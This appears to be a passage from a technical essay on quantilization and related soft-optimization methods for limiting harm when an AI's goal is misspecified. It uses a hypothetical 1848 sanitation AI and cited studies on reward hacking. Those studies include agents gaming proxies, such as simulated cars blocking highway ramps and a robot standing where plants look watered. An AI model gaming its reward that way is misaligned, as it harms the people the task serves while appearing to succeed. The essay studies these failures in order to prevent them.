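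Best-of-N sampling has to use one number both to search widely and to restrain the agent, while this method separates the two, so drawing more samples doesn't weaken the restraint. Let ε measure how often the score and the true reward disagree about which of two ordinary responses is better. Up to a constant factor, the agent falls short of any rival policy by at most

M × ε + 1/N + the rival's probability in excess of the cap.

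The first term has the same form as k/q. But Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the proportion of comparisons in which a response beats an ordinary one, so a catastrophic response counts as one loss, the same as a clumsily worded one. Their other main result, that well-tuned best-of-N sampling is close to optimal, is therefore little reassurance where harms are rare and enormous.

Restraint helps more when the score is poor. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* reports an experiment in which a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answered school mathematics problems and four reward models were used to choose among its answers. With the smallest reward model, taking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers (best-of-N) made accuracy 5.6 per cent worse than giving a single answer, while the more restrained χ² method made it 0.9 per cent better. With the largest reward model, best-of-N improved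 accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the χ² method by 12.4 per cent.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* distinguishes four ways the true reward can respond to stronger selection. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The last case may well apply to an AI that still ranks actions by miasma removed. Each reduction in q would then lead to more flushing, and the best choice would be plain imitation.

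### Predictors that are too sure of themselves

Ignorance can also produce the opposite error, too narrow a range of predictions. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to copy experts on tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Away from the recorded demonstrations, where the networks should have been less certain about what an expert would do, their predictions collapsed to almost a single movement. The collapse got worse as training went on.

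This made the KL penalty very large in places no expert had visited. If the agent's movements and the predicted ones have the same standard deviation σ but their averages are one unit apart, the divergence is 1/(2σ²). That is 0.5 when σ is 1 and 5,000 when σ is 0.01. A penalty that large pushes the agent towards the predicted movements, even though the prediction may be poor.

A quantilizer whose base distribution contains only one sort of action would do nearly the same thing whatever its q. If the program predicts with certainty that officers who know about microbes would double the flushing, setting q to 1 is no safer than setting it to 0.01. Designers might also mistake the lack of variety for agreement among experts.

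Rudner and colleagues fixed the problem by using a Gaussian process as the predictor, because its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Their agents learned faster as a result. However, a wide spread of predictions makes a quantilizer more likely to choose a high-scoring action that no person would take. This uncertainty is still better than false confidence, because the AI can detect it and do something other than sample from the predictions.

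### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted people. It ranks the models by their current weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it. If the plausible models disagree, the resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

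Suppose two equally plausible models predict what officers will do once they know about microbes.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart away refuse | 50% | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Close suspect pumps | 50% | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Shut off all the water | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

If shutting off all the water has the best score, a 0.1-quantilizer that uses the average probabilities always does it, while one that uses the lowest probabilities never does.

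The method works if the true model of the people is among those kept. Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem that the true model is kept forever with probability at least 1 − δ, provided α is less than δ times its initial weight. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the people do, so a KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the people.

The same inequality restores the quantilizer's guarantee, although the paper doesn't apply it to quantilizers. If the agent takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the imitator, it also does so at most 1/q times as often as real people. Its expected harm is then at most k/q, where k is measured on real people. The agent needs to ask for help only when the lowest probabilities add up to less than q. In the table they add up to 80 per cent, so a 0.1-quantilizer could act without asking. If they added up to 5 per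 cent, it would have to ask half the time.

Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Training several models separately and taking the lowest of their probabilities might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Models trained on the same records from before the discovery could easily miss the same possibilities. The theorem also requires real people whose behaviour a model can predict correctly. Officers who have just heard about microbes can answer the AI's questions, but there is no fact about what an expert who doesn't exist would do, so a model can't predict it correctly.

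Other researchers design the agent to be cautious about unfamiliar actions. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) have the agent treat hugely negative rewards as possible, so that after a run of good results it avoids untried schemes. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents a learning method that returns to a conservative policy when necessary, and proves that the method remains safe throughout learning. These methods help most when the familiar course is safe. But the officers of 1849 flushed the sewers every week, so every plausible model of them would predict flushing, and an AI that imitated them would flush without asking.

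## Ranking actions and choosing the quantile with doubtful utilities

Even an AI with a perfect base distribution needs a score to rank its actions and a quantile that sets how far down the ranking it may choose. In 1848 the town's designers based both on estimates of how much miasma each action would remove. Miasma doesn't exist, so those estimates measure nothing, and better predictions of what officers would do can't fix them.

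### When every action ties

If the AI's only goal was to remove miasma and it is certain that there is none, every action removes zero miasma, so all the actions tie. The AI's behaviour then depends on how it handles ties. If tied actions share the probability in proportion to D, the AI takes each action exactly as often as officers do, whatever its q, and its expected hidden cost is k instead of anything up to k/q. If it breaks ties arbitrarily, its behaviour depends on the order it uses. With q at 0.25, an order that started with flushing and then carting would have the AI flushing 40 per cent of the time, as before.

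Designers should therefore choose the proportional rule. It has no drawbacks for them, and it makes the agent fall back on imitation when its goal turns out to be empty.

The AI will probably never be certain that miasma doesn't exist. Suppose it still thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it does. The expected amount of miasma that each action removes shrinks to a millionth of what it was, but the order of the actions stays the same. A quantilizer uses only the order, so it will flush exactly as often as it did when it believed in miasma. To avoid this, the designers can have the AI treat very small differences in score as ties, or make q depend on how large the differences are.

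### When the ranking is noise

Scores can also vary between actions for reasons unrelated to what the actions achieve. In the earlier example, one of a thousand equally likely actions does hidden harm of 1,000. A random ranking puts that action in the top 100 one time in ten. A 0.1-quantilizer then has an expected harm of 10, and otherwise 0, so the average is 1, the same as for imitation. Benefits average out in the same way, so the small q gains nothing and makes the result more variable. An AI that drew up a new random ranking for every decision would be imitating people, but one that keeps the same random ranking does either ten times the officers' expected harm or none.

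In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. They note that random choice helps because the errors tend to be in exactly the states the agent wants to reach, and that it would achieve nothing if the errors fell in random places.

Everitt and colleagues also describe how quantilization can fail even when the agent samples from many options. Suppose one state has a falsely high reward and there are many ways to reach and leave it. Many different policies then score well because they visit that state, and sampling among them only varies the route. In the town, a hundred different work plans could fill the top tenth because they all end with the filth in the river. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by sampling among policies that collect their rewards from separate states, but they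 say their algorithm is for theoretical purposes only.

A ranking can be worse than noise. Laidlaw and colleagues call a score a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a proxy for short commutes because the two correlate when people drive normally. A score equal to minus the true reward isn't a proxy, and an agent that does badly by pursuing it has been pursuing the wrong objective. If the actions that remove the most "miasma" are the ones that kill the most people, the AI's ranking has much the same problem, and the designers should discard it instead of looking for a better q.

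### Refactoring and splintering

A split term leaves the AI with too many rankings. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a vocabulary for this. Let R be a reward function defined on the old world model, and let φ again translate new situations into old ones. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model that agrees with R wherever the old model applied:

R*(e) = R(φ(e))

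Usually, many reward functions in a richer world model match the old one on familiar cases. In one of Armstrong's examples, a reward counts red objects in a place where every red object is also a smooth cube. In a model that records colour, texture and shape, the reward could count red objects, smooth objects, cubes, or any weighted average of these, and give the same total. The choice between them matters only when an object has some of these features but not others, such as a furry red cube.

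One can always invent a perverse refactoring, such as one that counts every red object except one particular cube, so Armstrong considers only natural refactorings, which have simple definitions and roughly match the old scores. The new model splinters the reward if two natural refactorings disagree noticeably. Words like "simple" and "noticeably" are vague, as Armstrong admits, so splintering is a matter of degree.

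For the diamond AI, for example, "carbon of any kind" and "carbon without extra neutrons" give practically the same score to every diamond the designers had in mind, but different scores to a diamond made of carbon-14.

Miasma fits less well. The stench and the sulphuretted hydrogen are both plausible refactorings, since flushing carries both away from the houses and the old goal scored flushing highly. But if the AI reads "miasma" as the microbes that reach people, flushing gets a terrible score. This contradicts the old score for a familiar action, so the microbe reading isn't a refactoring by the strict definition. The definition assumes that the old scores were right about familiar situations. When they were wrong, it can exclude the meaning the designers would most want.

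Armstrong also warns against translating a reward one model at a time. Suppose the AI's first new model includes smells but no microbes. The natural refactoring is "remove the stench". When the AI later learns about microbes, "remove the stench" still has a clear meaning, so the AI detects no split. It would detect one if it went back to the situations the designers originally described and considered what else the designers could have meant.

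### Acting on two candidate meanings

Suppose the AI has narrowed the meaning of "miasma" to two candidates and can rank every action by each. It could choose one candidate by coin toss and quantilize by it. It could sample only from actions in the top tenth by both. Or it could quantilize by a combined ranking, based on either the average of each action's two ranks or the lower of the two.

The table compares these when the two rankings are independent, meaning that an action's rank under one candidate doesn't help predict its rank under the other. Ranks run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

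| Method | Largest density ratio | Average rank by each candidate | Lowest possible rank by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between two 0.1-quantilizers | 10 | 72.5 | 0 |
| Top tenth by average rank | 10 | 85 | 55 |
| Top tenth by lower rank | 10 | 84 | 68 |
| Overlap of the two top tenths | 100 | 95 | 90 |

The coin toss keeps the ratio at 10 because each quantilizer contributes at most five times an action's usual probability. The overlap contains only a tenth of a tenth of D, so sampling from it makes its actions 100 times as likely as they are among people and raises the limit on hidden cost from 10k to 100k. Designers could easily miss this because requiring an action to do well by both meanings sounds more cautious.

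Ranking each action by the lower of its two ranks is the safe version of the same idea. It amounts to widening both top fractions until their overlap holds a tenth of D, which here takes the top 31.6 per cent by each candidate. At the same density ratio, the coin toss does worse by both candidates because it ignores each of them half the time.

If the candidates are opposed, so that the best action by one is the worst by the other, their top tenths have no actions in common, and an AI that samples from the overlap has nothing to choose. Choosing a candidate by coin toss always leads to an action from the other candidate's bottom tenth. Ranking actions by the lower of their two ranks favors those that are mediocre by both. If the AI uses the average rank, every action ties at 50 and it goes back to imitating people, which is probably the best of these results for a fallback. But if the rankings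 aren't exact opposites, the averages will differ slightly and the AI will select on those trivial differences.

All these methods work only if the right meaning is among the candidates. If the only candidates are the stench and the sulphuretted hydrogen, flushing ranks first under both, but that agreement is not evidence that flushing is safe.

### Keeping only the terms that survive

Most goals have several terms, so the AI could drop the one that failed and rank actions by the rest. De Blanc's method of translating utilities would instead keep every term. It would give every new state a level of miasma and so preserve a ranking that favours flushing.

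If the town's instruction was to remove filth and miasma at the least expense, dropping miasma leaves filth and expense. Flushing still ranks first because it is far cheaper than carting. But miasma was the only term related to health, so without it the score leaves out health, and k has to cover it. Carey proved that if the missing part of the goal could include unlimited benefits as well as harms, only imitation keeps any guarantee.

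*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether leaving terms out of a reward can be safe. In the paper, a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper shows that making a goal narrower usually doesn't produce an unhackable proxy. If the agent may choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

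The condition is so strict because it also applies to random policies. Suppose three jobs have true values of 0, 1 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 9 and 10. The proxy ranks the jobs correctly. But tossing a coin to choose between the worst and best jobs gives an average of 5 on both measures, so an agent that switched from the coin toss to always doing the middle job would raise its proxy score from 5 to 9 and lower the true value from 5 to 1.

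A quantilizer wouldn't make that switch, because it uses only the order of the jobs, which is right. So a quantilizer needs less than unhackability. But the surviving terms often get even the order wrong, as with the cheap flushing and the expensive carting.

Surviving terms are fairly safe to use when they are unrelated to what the failed term was protecting. Suppose one of them rewards answering householders' complaints quickly, and the quick jobs are no more dangerous than the slow ones. Choosing from the top tenth by speed then causes as much harm, on average, as the officers do, and the town gets quicker service. But somebody has to use the new world model to check that speed and danger are unrelated.

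### The best guaranteed value

In Taylor's worst-case version of the problem, the best q is the one that maximizes the guaranteed value, expected U minus k/q. The calculation is easy if the scores under D are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum M. The top fraction q then has an average score of M(1 − q/2), so the guarantee is

G(q) = M(1 − q/2) − k/q.

Each equal cut in q raises the first term by the same amount, but it raises the possible hidden cost by more and more. The two effects balance when M/2 = k/q², which gives

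q = √(2k/M),

or q = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. M and k must be in the same units, such as lives saved and lost.

If M is 100 and k is 0.5, the best q is 0.1. The top tenth of actions scores 95 on average and the hidden cost is at most 5, so the guarantee is 90. Suppose the designers then learn that the best action does much less good than they thought and that ordinary actions do much more harm, so that M is 10 and k is 5. If they leave q at 0.1, the guarantee falls to 9.5 − 50 = −40.5. If they use the formula again, it gives q = 1 and a guarantee of 5 − 5 = 0.

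For scores that aren't evenly spread, designers can start with a very small quantile and widen it. At each step, they multiply each higher-scoring action's margin over the cut-off score by its probability under D, then add up the results. They stop when the total reaches k. In the first example, the top tenth beats the cut-off by 5 on average, so the total is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the total never reaches k, the best q is 1.

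With evenly spread scores, a quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation only if q exceeds 2k/M. At first this allows any q above 0.01. After the discovery, 2k/M is 1, so no quantilizer meets this condition.

The formula also handles an AI that is nearly sure miasma doesn't exist. If M is 100 when miasma exists, and the AI gives this a probability of p, the expected scores range from 0 to 100p. With k at 0.5, the best q is 0.1 when p is 1, about 0.32 when p is 0.1, and 1 when p is 0.01 or less. The ranking of the actions never changes, but the AI stops using it once the possible gains are too small to justify the risk.

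### When to do nothing

Under Taylor's rule, the agent should do nothing, which has a value of zero, unless some quantilizer guarantees more than that. Taylor lets the agent act with any probability, but a probability between 0 and 1 never beats both always acting and never acting.

When scores are spread evenly from 0 to M, the best q reaches 1 at M = 2k, which is also where the guarantee falls to zero. An agent that followed Taylor's rule would therefore never have a reason to imitate people, and would either quantilize with q below 1 or stop.

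This is because the worst ordinary job in the example is no better than doing nothing. Suppose instead that the scores run from 5 to 15, so every job is worth at least 5 more than doing nothing, and k is still 5. The best q is still 1, but the average score is now 10, and imitation guarantees 5. The choice between imitating and stopping depends on how much better ordinary work is than no work. That difference can't be determined from a ranking, because adding 5 to every score leaves the order unchanged.

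A discovery can also overturn this figure. In 1848 nearly everyone thought that a town would be far worse off without sanitary work. They were probably right about carting waste away, but badly wrong about flushing it out above a water intake.

### Is there a right quantile?

In *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, Armstrong argues that there is no principled way to set q. Designers know roughly how a maximizer and an imitator will behave. To choose a q in between, they would need to know how true utility varies with q, which they can't work out because they can't fully define true utility.

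Armstrong imagines two such graphs. In one, true utility collapses if q falls below a critical value. In the other, q can safely go much lower, and must do so for the agent to do well. The designers may be unable to rule out either case, and there may be no q that suits both. The formula for the guarantee shows the same problem. Here M is 100 and only k varies.

| True k | q = 0.1 | q = 0.316 | q = 1 |
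|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 82.6 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 45 | 68.4 | 45 |
| 50 | −405 | −73.9 | 0 |

Each q is the best choice in one row. Armstrong's claim is a little too strong, since Taylor's formula is a principled way to set q if designers know k. Otherwise, the formula only replaces one unknown number with another.

The table suggests that designers who have just found out they were wrong about k should prefer a q that is too large over one that is too small. If k is 0.5, using q = 0.316 instead of 0.1 loses about 7. If k is 50, using q = 0.316 instead of 1 loses about 74.

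The proxy scores an agent uses to rank actions can rise smoothly past a critical value, because the collapse is in the true utility. Lovick's figures for the cost of flushing, for example, did not reflect what happened downstream. A critical value therefore need not show up as a large gap in the scores, contrary to one reader's objection to Armstrong's post.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a small example that pairs one base distribution with two different proxies. The true reward starts at about 0.31. As an agent optimizes proxy A harder, the true reward climbs to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. With proxy B, the true reward falls from the start, because B's largest error is on an output that is already common. The largest error is 0.9 for both proxies, so designers who knew only that number couldn't tell whether to optimize a little or not at all. Flushing resembles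 the proxy B case because it was a common job, so even a mild quantilizer could make it the usual one.

It isn't always clear which action would be cautious. Armstrong asks what an AI should do if it finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. The answer depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

### Growing more conservative as the goal splinters

Armstrong suggests that an AI should become conservative when its reward function splinters, and very conservative when it splinters a lot. The AI can then optimize fairly hard while all the natural refactorings agree and move towards imitation as they diverge, so the designers don't have to find one q for every situation. In the earlier table of four actions, raising q from 0.1 to 1 reduces how often the AI chooses flushing from every time to one time in ten.

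Armstrong gives no formula for this, but Taylor's can be used with an estimate of k. The estimate is the average, under D, of how far U exceeds the lowest score that any natural refactoring gives each action. Suppose U runs evenly from 0 to 100. If some refactoring scores one action in a hundred 50 points lower than U does, the estimate is 0.5 and q is 0.1. If the disagreement affects one action in ten, the estimate is 5 and q is 0.316. If it affects every action, the estimate is 50 and q is 1, so the AI imitates. This is close to inverse reward design, in which the AI considers every reward function that could explain its instructions and plans for the worst of them.

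The estimate is only as good as the list of refactorings. An AI that knew about the stench and the sulphuretted hydrogen but not the microbes would find almost no disagreement over flushing, so it would set k near zero and choose a tiny q when it was most mistaken. An empty term with no natural refactorings gives no estimate, and the designers would have to specify separately that the AI should then imitate or stop.

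Splintering is still a useful warning sign for when to switch to a fallback, because it occurs when the world model changes. Armstrong points out that AIXI, a theoretical ideal reasoning agent, would detect nothing special when it moved from classical to quantum physics, because it would only shift probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation.

### Estimating the error from data

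Everitt and colleagues derive a threshold from the share of states that are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward is wrong. In the simplest case, the agent can stay in any state it chooses, rewards run from 0 to 1, and for every s between 0 and 1, at least a fraction s of the states have an observed reward of 1 − s or more. If at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt, the agent should pick a state at random from those with observed rewards of at least 1 − √f. Its long-run average reward is at least (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the agent gets at least about 0.94, whereas the maximizing agents in the same paper can get almost nothing.

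This has the same square-root form as Taylor's rule. If each corrupt state can hide a cost of 1, then k is f, and the earlier formula gives a fraction of √(2f) instead of √f. They differ because Everitt and colleagues count only the threshold reward for each honest state, rather than the average of the rewards above the threshold.

But the designers have to know f. Before the discovery, they might have thought the AI's scores were wrong for one job in a thousand, but afterwards they may have to allow for all of them being wrong. If f is 1, the threshold is 0, so the agent picks from every state and the guarantee is worthless.

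In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen objects to choosing q from a limit on hidden cost because designers don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much. He proposes instead measuring how well the AI's beliefs about utility fit the facts. The AI has a probability distribution over each policy's true value. Its loss on a policy is the negative logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true value, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. A generalization bound from learning theory gives a number B that the average loss under D is unlikely to exceed.

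The rest resembles Taylor's argument. If the designers add a constant C so that the loss is never negative, the average under a q-quantilizer satisfies

average loss + C ≤ (B + C)/q.

The agent considers every utility function that satisfies this condition and chooses the randomized policy whose worst case is best. As its beliefs become more reliable, B falls and the agent optimizes harder. This policy is often exactly a quantilizer, but sometimes it also excludes the very top of the ranking, where the agent's estimates are noisiest.

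The simplest way to get such a bound is to hold back some of the data. Suppose each overstatement must lie between 0 and 100, and the designers set aside 1,000 past jobs and find that the AI's scores overstate the jobs' true value by 0.5 on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, they can be 95 per cent confident that k is below about 4.4. With M at 100, they should then use a q of about 0.3 instead of 0.1. With 100,000 jobs, the bound on k falls to about 0.9 and q to 0.13.

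Bounds from theory alone tend to be much looser. Gillen cites an upper bound of about 16 per cent on the error of a digit-reading program whose actual error is about 1.8 per cent. An estimate of k that is nine times too high makes q three times too large, but this errs in the safer direction.

All this requires examples that are labelled with their true utility and drawn from the same distribution as the AI's future decisions. The town's examples meet neither condition. In 1848 the AI's designers would have checked its scores against their own estimates of miasma removed, and it might have passed every time. Gillen suggests that the AI's uncertainty could grow with distance from its training data. That would help with a strange new scheme, but not with flushing, which was at the centre of the data.

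The 2023 *AISC Team Report: Soft Optimization, Bayes and Goodhart*, by Gillen's team at the AI Safety Camp research programme, argues that an agent with correct beliefs about its proxy's errors doesn't need quantilization and should just maximize expected utility. In one example, true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and some actions have far noisier scores than others. A very high score is most likely a large error, so the expected true value at the top of the ranking falls to the average of zero. The best actions have modest scores, so sampling from the top would miss them. In another example, errors from several sources produce more than one peak in expected true value, as Armstrong had suspected they might.

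But if the agent's beliefs about the errors are wrong, it is again maximizing a faulty proxy, now one that depends on those beliefs. The team returned to milder optimizers for this reason, though it had not finished testing them. The town's AI could have discounted its scores for flushing only if it had already suspected a problem with the water.

The designers can replace some of the lost knowledge by labelling old jobs again. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores and finds the point where further selection stops helping. In one experiment, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses. From around 50 samples onward, well-tuned selection got about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-N sampling. The designers need to calibrate only once, but they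 need true scores to do it.

For the town, deaths would be a much better label than miasma, because a clerk can count them without any theory of disease. But it is hard to connect deaths to particular jobs. London's figures for 1849 left out the victims' water supply, so nobody could have used them to score a flush upstream of an intake.

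## A fallback that lasts for many decisions

The k/q limit applies to a single decision. If the town's AI issues one work order a day and nobody repairs its goal for a hundred days, it makes a hundred decisions under the fallback. The limit on their combined effect can be much weaker than the limit on each one.

### Two games

Taylor illustrates this with two identical games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score, and D makes every number equally likely. With q at 1/8, the agent can quantilize each game separately, making both numbers at least 0.875. It can also treat the two numbers as one action and pick from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to 1.5 or more.

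Suppose the only hidden harm comes from naming two numbers above 0.875. A pair drawn from D does this one time in 64. An agent that quantilizes the games separately does it every time, so it causes 64 times as much harm as D. An agent that quantilizes the pair does it one time in eight, so it causes eight times as much.

The separate method has a higher average score, about 1.88 against 1.67, but only because it takes more risk. Lowering its limit to eight would require a q of about 0.35 in each game, and its average score would fall to about 1.65.

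### A hundred decisions

An agent that quantilizes n decisions separately can make a particular series of choices up to (1/q)ⁿ times as often as people do. With q at 0.5, the limit on harm over ten decisions is 1,024 times the harm people would do over the same decisions.

Designers can also set a limit for the whole series and calculate q from it. To keep a series of n decisions within ten times the human level, they need a q of 10^(−1/n) for each decision. For 100 decisions, q is about 0.977, so the AI may discard only the worst 2.3 per cent of what officers do each day. The table shows how little this raises the average score if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and imitation averages 0.5. In the last column, the AI instead picks a complete plan from the best tenth of all plans.

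| Decisions | q for each decision | Average score, separate choices | Average score, whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Choosing whole plans is better, but over 1,000 decisions even that hardly differs from imitation. A limit of ten gives the AI about 3.3 bits of choice in total, so a longer series leaves fewer bits per decision on average.

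Carey handled the three simulated games this way. Each "action" was a strategy for a whole game, scored by its total for the game, so in theory the 0.01-quantilizer's factor of 100 applied once per game rather than at every move.

A town's AI can't fix a hundred days of orders in advance, because it has to respond to storms and outbreaks, but it could choose a person to imitate. Suppose it draws ten officers at random, estimates which of them would do best, and imitates that officer until somebody repairs the goal. However long the fallback lasts, no series of orders becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be under an officer picked at random. But if the AI picks a new officer this way every month, the factors of ten multiply, and after four months a series of orders could be up to 10,000 times as likely.

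### When harms add up

The limit of (1/q)ⁿ is a worst case. If the harm from each order doesn't depend on the other orders, the AI's expected harm is at most 1/q times the officers', both on each day and in total. With q at 0.5, the AI's expected harm is at most twice the officers', whether it runs for ten days or a thousand.

This additive assumption is often false. Suppose the river can carry off one day's flushing, but seven days in a row foul an intake. If officers have a 20 per cent chance of flushing each day, independent of other days, they flush all seven days in about one week in 78,000. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks flushing first flushes on 40 per cent of days, so it flushes all seven days in about one week in 610, which is 128 times as often. A 0.2-quantilizer with the same ranking flushes every day.

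In this example, much of the danger comes from a D that ignores past orders. Real officers who had flushed a sewer six days running would have little reason to flush it again. If D accounts for recent orders, it gives a seventh flush a low probability, and the AI can raise that probability by at most a factor of 1/q.

Taylor describes an extreme case in which all the harm comes from the pattern of actions. A trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and under D it does each half the time. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. If the trades spelled out a dangerous program, the result could be disastrous. Yet the AI would never have been more than twice as likely as D to make any one trade, even though the density ratio of the whole series would be 2 to the power of a million.

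Taylor doesn't expect a quantilizer to do this, since it would rank trades by profit and not by what they spell out. It seems to Taylor that quantilizing each decision separately is usually safe. Finding an assumption about costs that permits this but rules out the trading disaster is difficult, and Taylor left it as an open question.

### Limiting the time spent in each state

Seven days of flushing do harm because of the state they leave the river in. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) completes a version of quantilization that attaches hidden costs to states and adds them up over time. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. The agent scores points for the states it visits, and each state may also have a hidden, nonnegative cost.

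A "quantilal" policy is one that maximizes

average score − k × (largest ratio of the AI's time in any state to the officers' time in it),

where k is the average hidden cost of the states that officers' work leads to. This is Taylor's worst-case formula with time in states in place of the probabilities of actions. Suppose officers' work leaves sewage at an intake on 2 per cent of days, at a cost of 50 a day, so k is 1. If the largest ratio is 10, the AI leaves sewage there on at most 20 per cent of days and its average cost is at most 10. The limit doesn't grow with the number of decisions.

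Kosoy gives each day less weight than the day before, by a constant factor. This suits a fallback because a constant daily chance of repair has the same effect. If somebody has a 1 per cent chance of repairing the goal each day, the fallback lasts 100 days on average, and each day's weight is the probability that the fallback is still running. The total harm the AI is expected to do before the repair is then at most the largest ratio times the harm officers would do in the same period.

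The policy isn't a matter of taking the top fraction of states, because the AI has to pass through some states to reach others. But a computer can find it with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints that are all simple weighted sums. The unknowns are the guaranteed value V and, for every state and action, the share of time the AI spends in that state taking that action. The program makes V as large as possible, subject to these constraints:

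- The shares are not negative and add up to 1.
- The time in each state matches what the starting point and the AI's earlier actions lead to.
- The AI spends no time in states that the officers would never reach.
- For every state, V is at most the average score minus k times the ratio for that state.

The solution is a policy that depends only on the present state, though it may have to choose actions at random. Computing it takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder here than ordinary maximizing. But the problem can be very large. For example, a town with 50 sewers, each either clean or foul, has about 10¹⁵ states.

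The AI also needs to know how its actions change the state, and the town's AI has just learned that it was wrong about this. It has to use the new world model to recalculate both its own policy and how much time the officers spend in each state.

Recalculating is also risky, because a quantilal policy depends on the starting state. Suppose the AI's orders have brought the town into a state that officers seldom reach. If the AI recalculates from there, it compares itself with officers who begin in that state, so staying there no longer looks unusual. An AI that does this after every discovery gets a new allowance each time, and the factors multiply again. To prevent this, it has to keep the original starting point and count the time it has already spent in each state.

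### What counts as a state

The limit depends on which states the world model distinguishes. Suppose the old model has a state called "sewers clean", which holds on 40 per cent of the officers' days. If the largest ratio is 2, the AI can keep the town in that state on 80 per cent of days. The new model also records where the sewage went. On one in 20 of the officers' clean days, or 2 per cent of all days, the sewage went to an intake.

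Under the old model, the AI could send the sewage to the intake on all of its clean days, 40 times as often as the officers do. Under the new one, the same maximum ratio of 2 lets it do so on at most 4 per cent of days. As with actions, dividing states more finely can raise the largest ratio but never lower it, so a policy that stayed within the limit under the old model may exceed it under the new one.

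A finer model therefore gives more protection but leaves the AI less freedom. If each state included a full record of past orders, the limit would cover every harmful pattern, including the one in Taylor's trading case, because each pattern would be its own state. But the AI would in effect be choosing among whole plans again, with the same small gains. A hundred yes-or-no decisions give more than 10³⁰ possible records.

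Designers can choose something in between, such as a state that records the past week's flushing, but they have to guess which parts of the past matter.

### Experiments with limits on states

Laidlaw and colleagues explain why limits on single actions can fail over time. In their traffic simulation, AI-controlled cars learned to block the ramps onto a highway, which kept traffic on the highway moving fast. Stopping on a ramp for a second is normal, but drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on differences in the states and actions an agent reaches can guarantee an improvement in true reward, while almost no penalty on differences in action probabilities can do so in general.

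The table shows the true reward achieved with the chi-squared penalty in three of their tasks (higher is better). In the tomato task, a robot is supposed to water plants but can stand in a spot where all of them look watered.

| Task | Base policy | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on states | Penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,290 | −2,180 | −1,150 |
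| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 |

The combined penalty beat the penalty on action probabilities in all three tasks. Penalizing states alone did best in the pandemic task but barely helped in traffic. These results use the best of several penalty strengths in each case, which designers couldn't identify without seeing the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng's *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against the worst true reward that would fit the proxy, which is conceptually closer to Kosoy's approach. They report that this gives better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

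Sometimes no penalty strength works. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, took three ready-made policies for each of four small grid worlds: a safe one, one that exploited the faulty reward and one trained on the true reward. They checked whether any penalty on differences from the safe policy's states would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. They tried two divergences and two ways of adding randomness in each world, which gave 16 combinations, and did ten runs of each. In nine combinations, no penalty strength worked in any run, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement.

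This test used KL and chi-squared penalties rather than a cap on the largest ratio, but a cap can fail for the same reason if good new behaviour leads to states that people rarely reach. Opryshko and colleagues propose that the agent judge each new experience by its existing values and learn from it only if the result is good by those values. This worked well in their tests, but it would be a poor choice after a referent failure, because the town's AI would judge each new experience by values defined in terms of miasma.

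### Sampling states when rewards are corrupt

The simpler quantilizer in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* draws one state at random from those above its reward threshold and stays there permanently, so its risk does not multiply across decisions.

The quantilizer's guarantee holds only if the share of states with false rewards is limited. Everitt and colleagues prove that without such a limit, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

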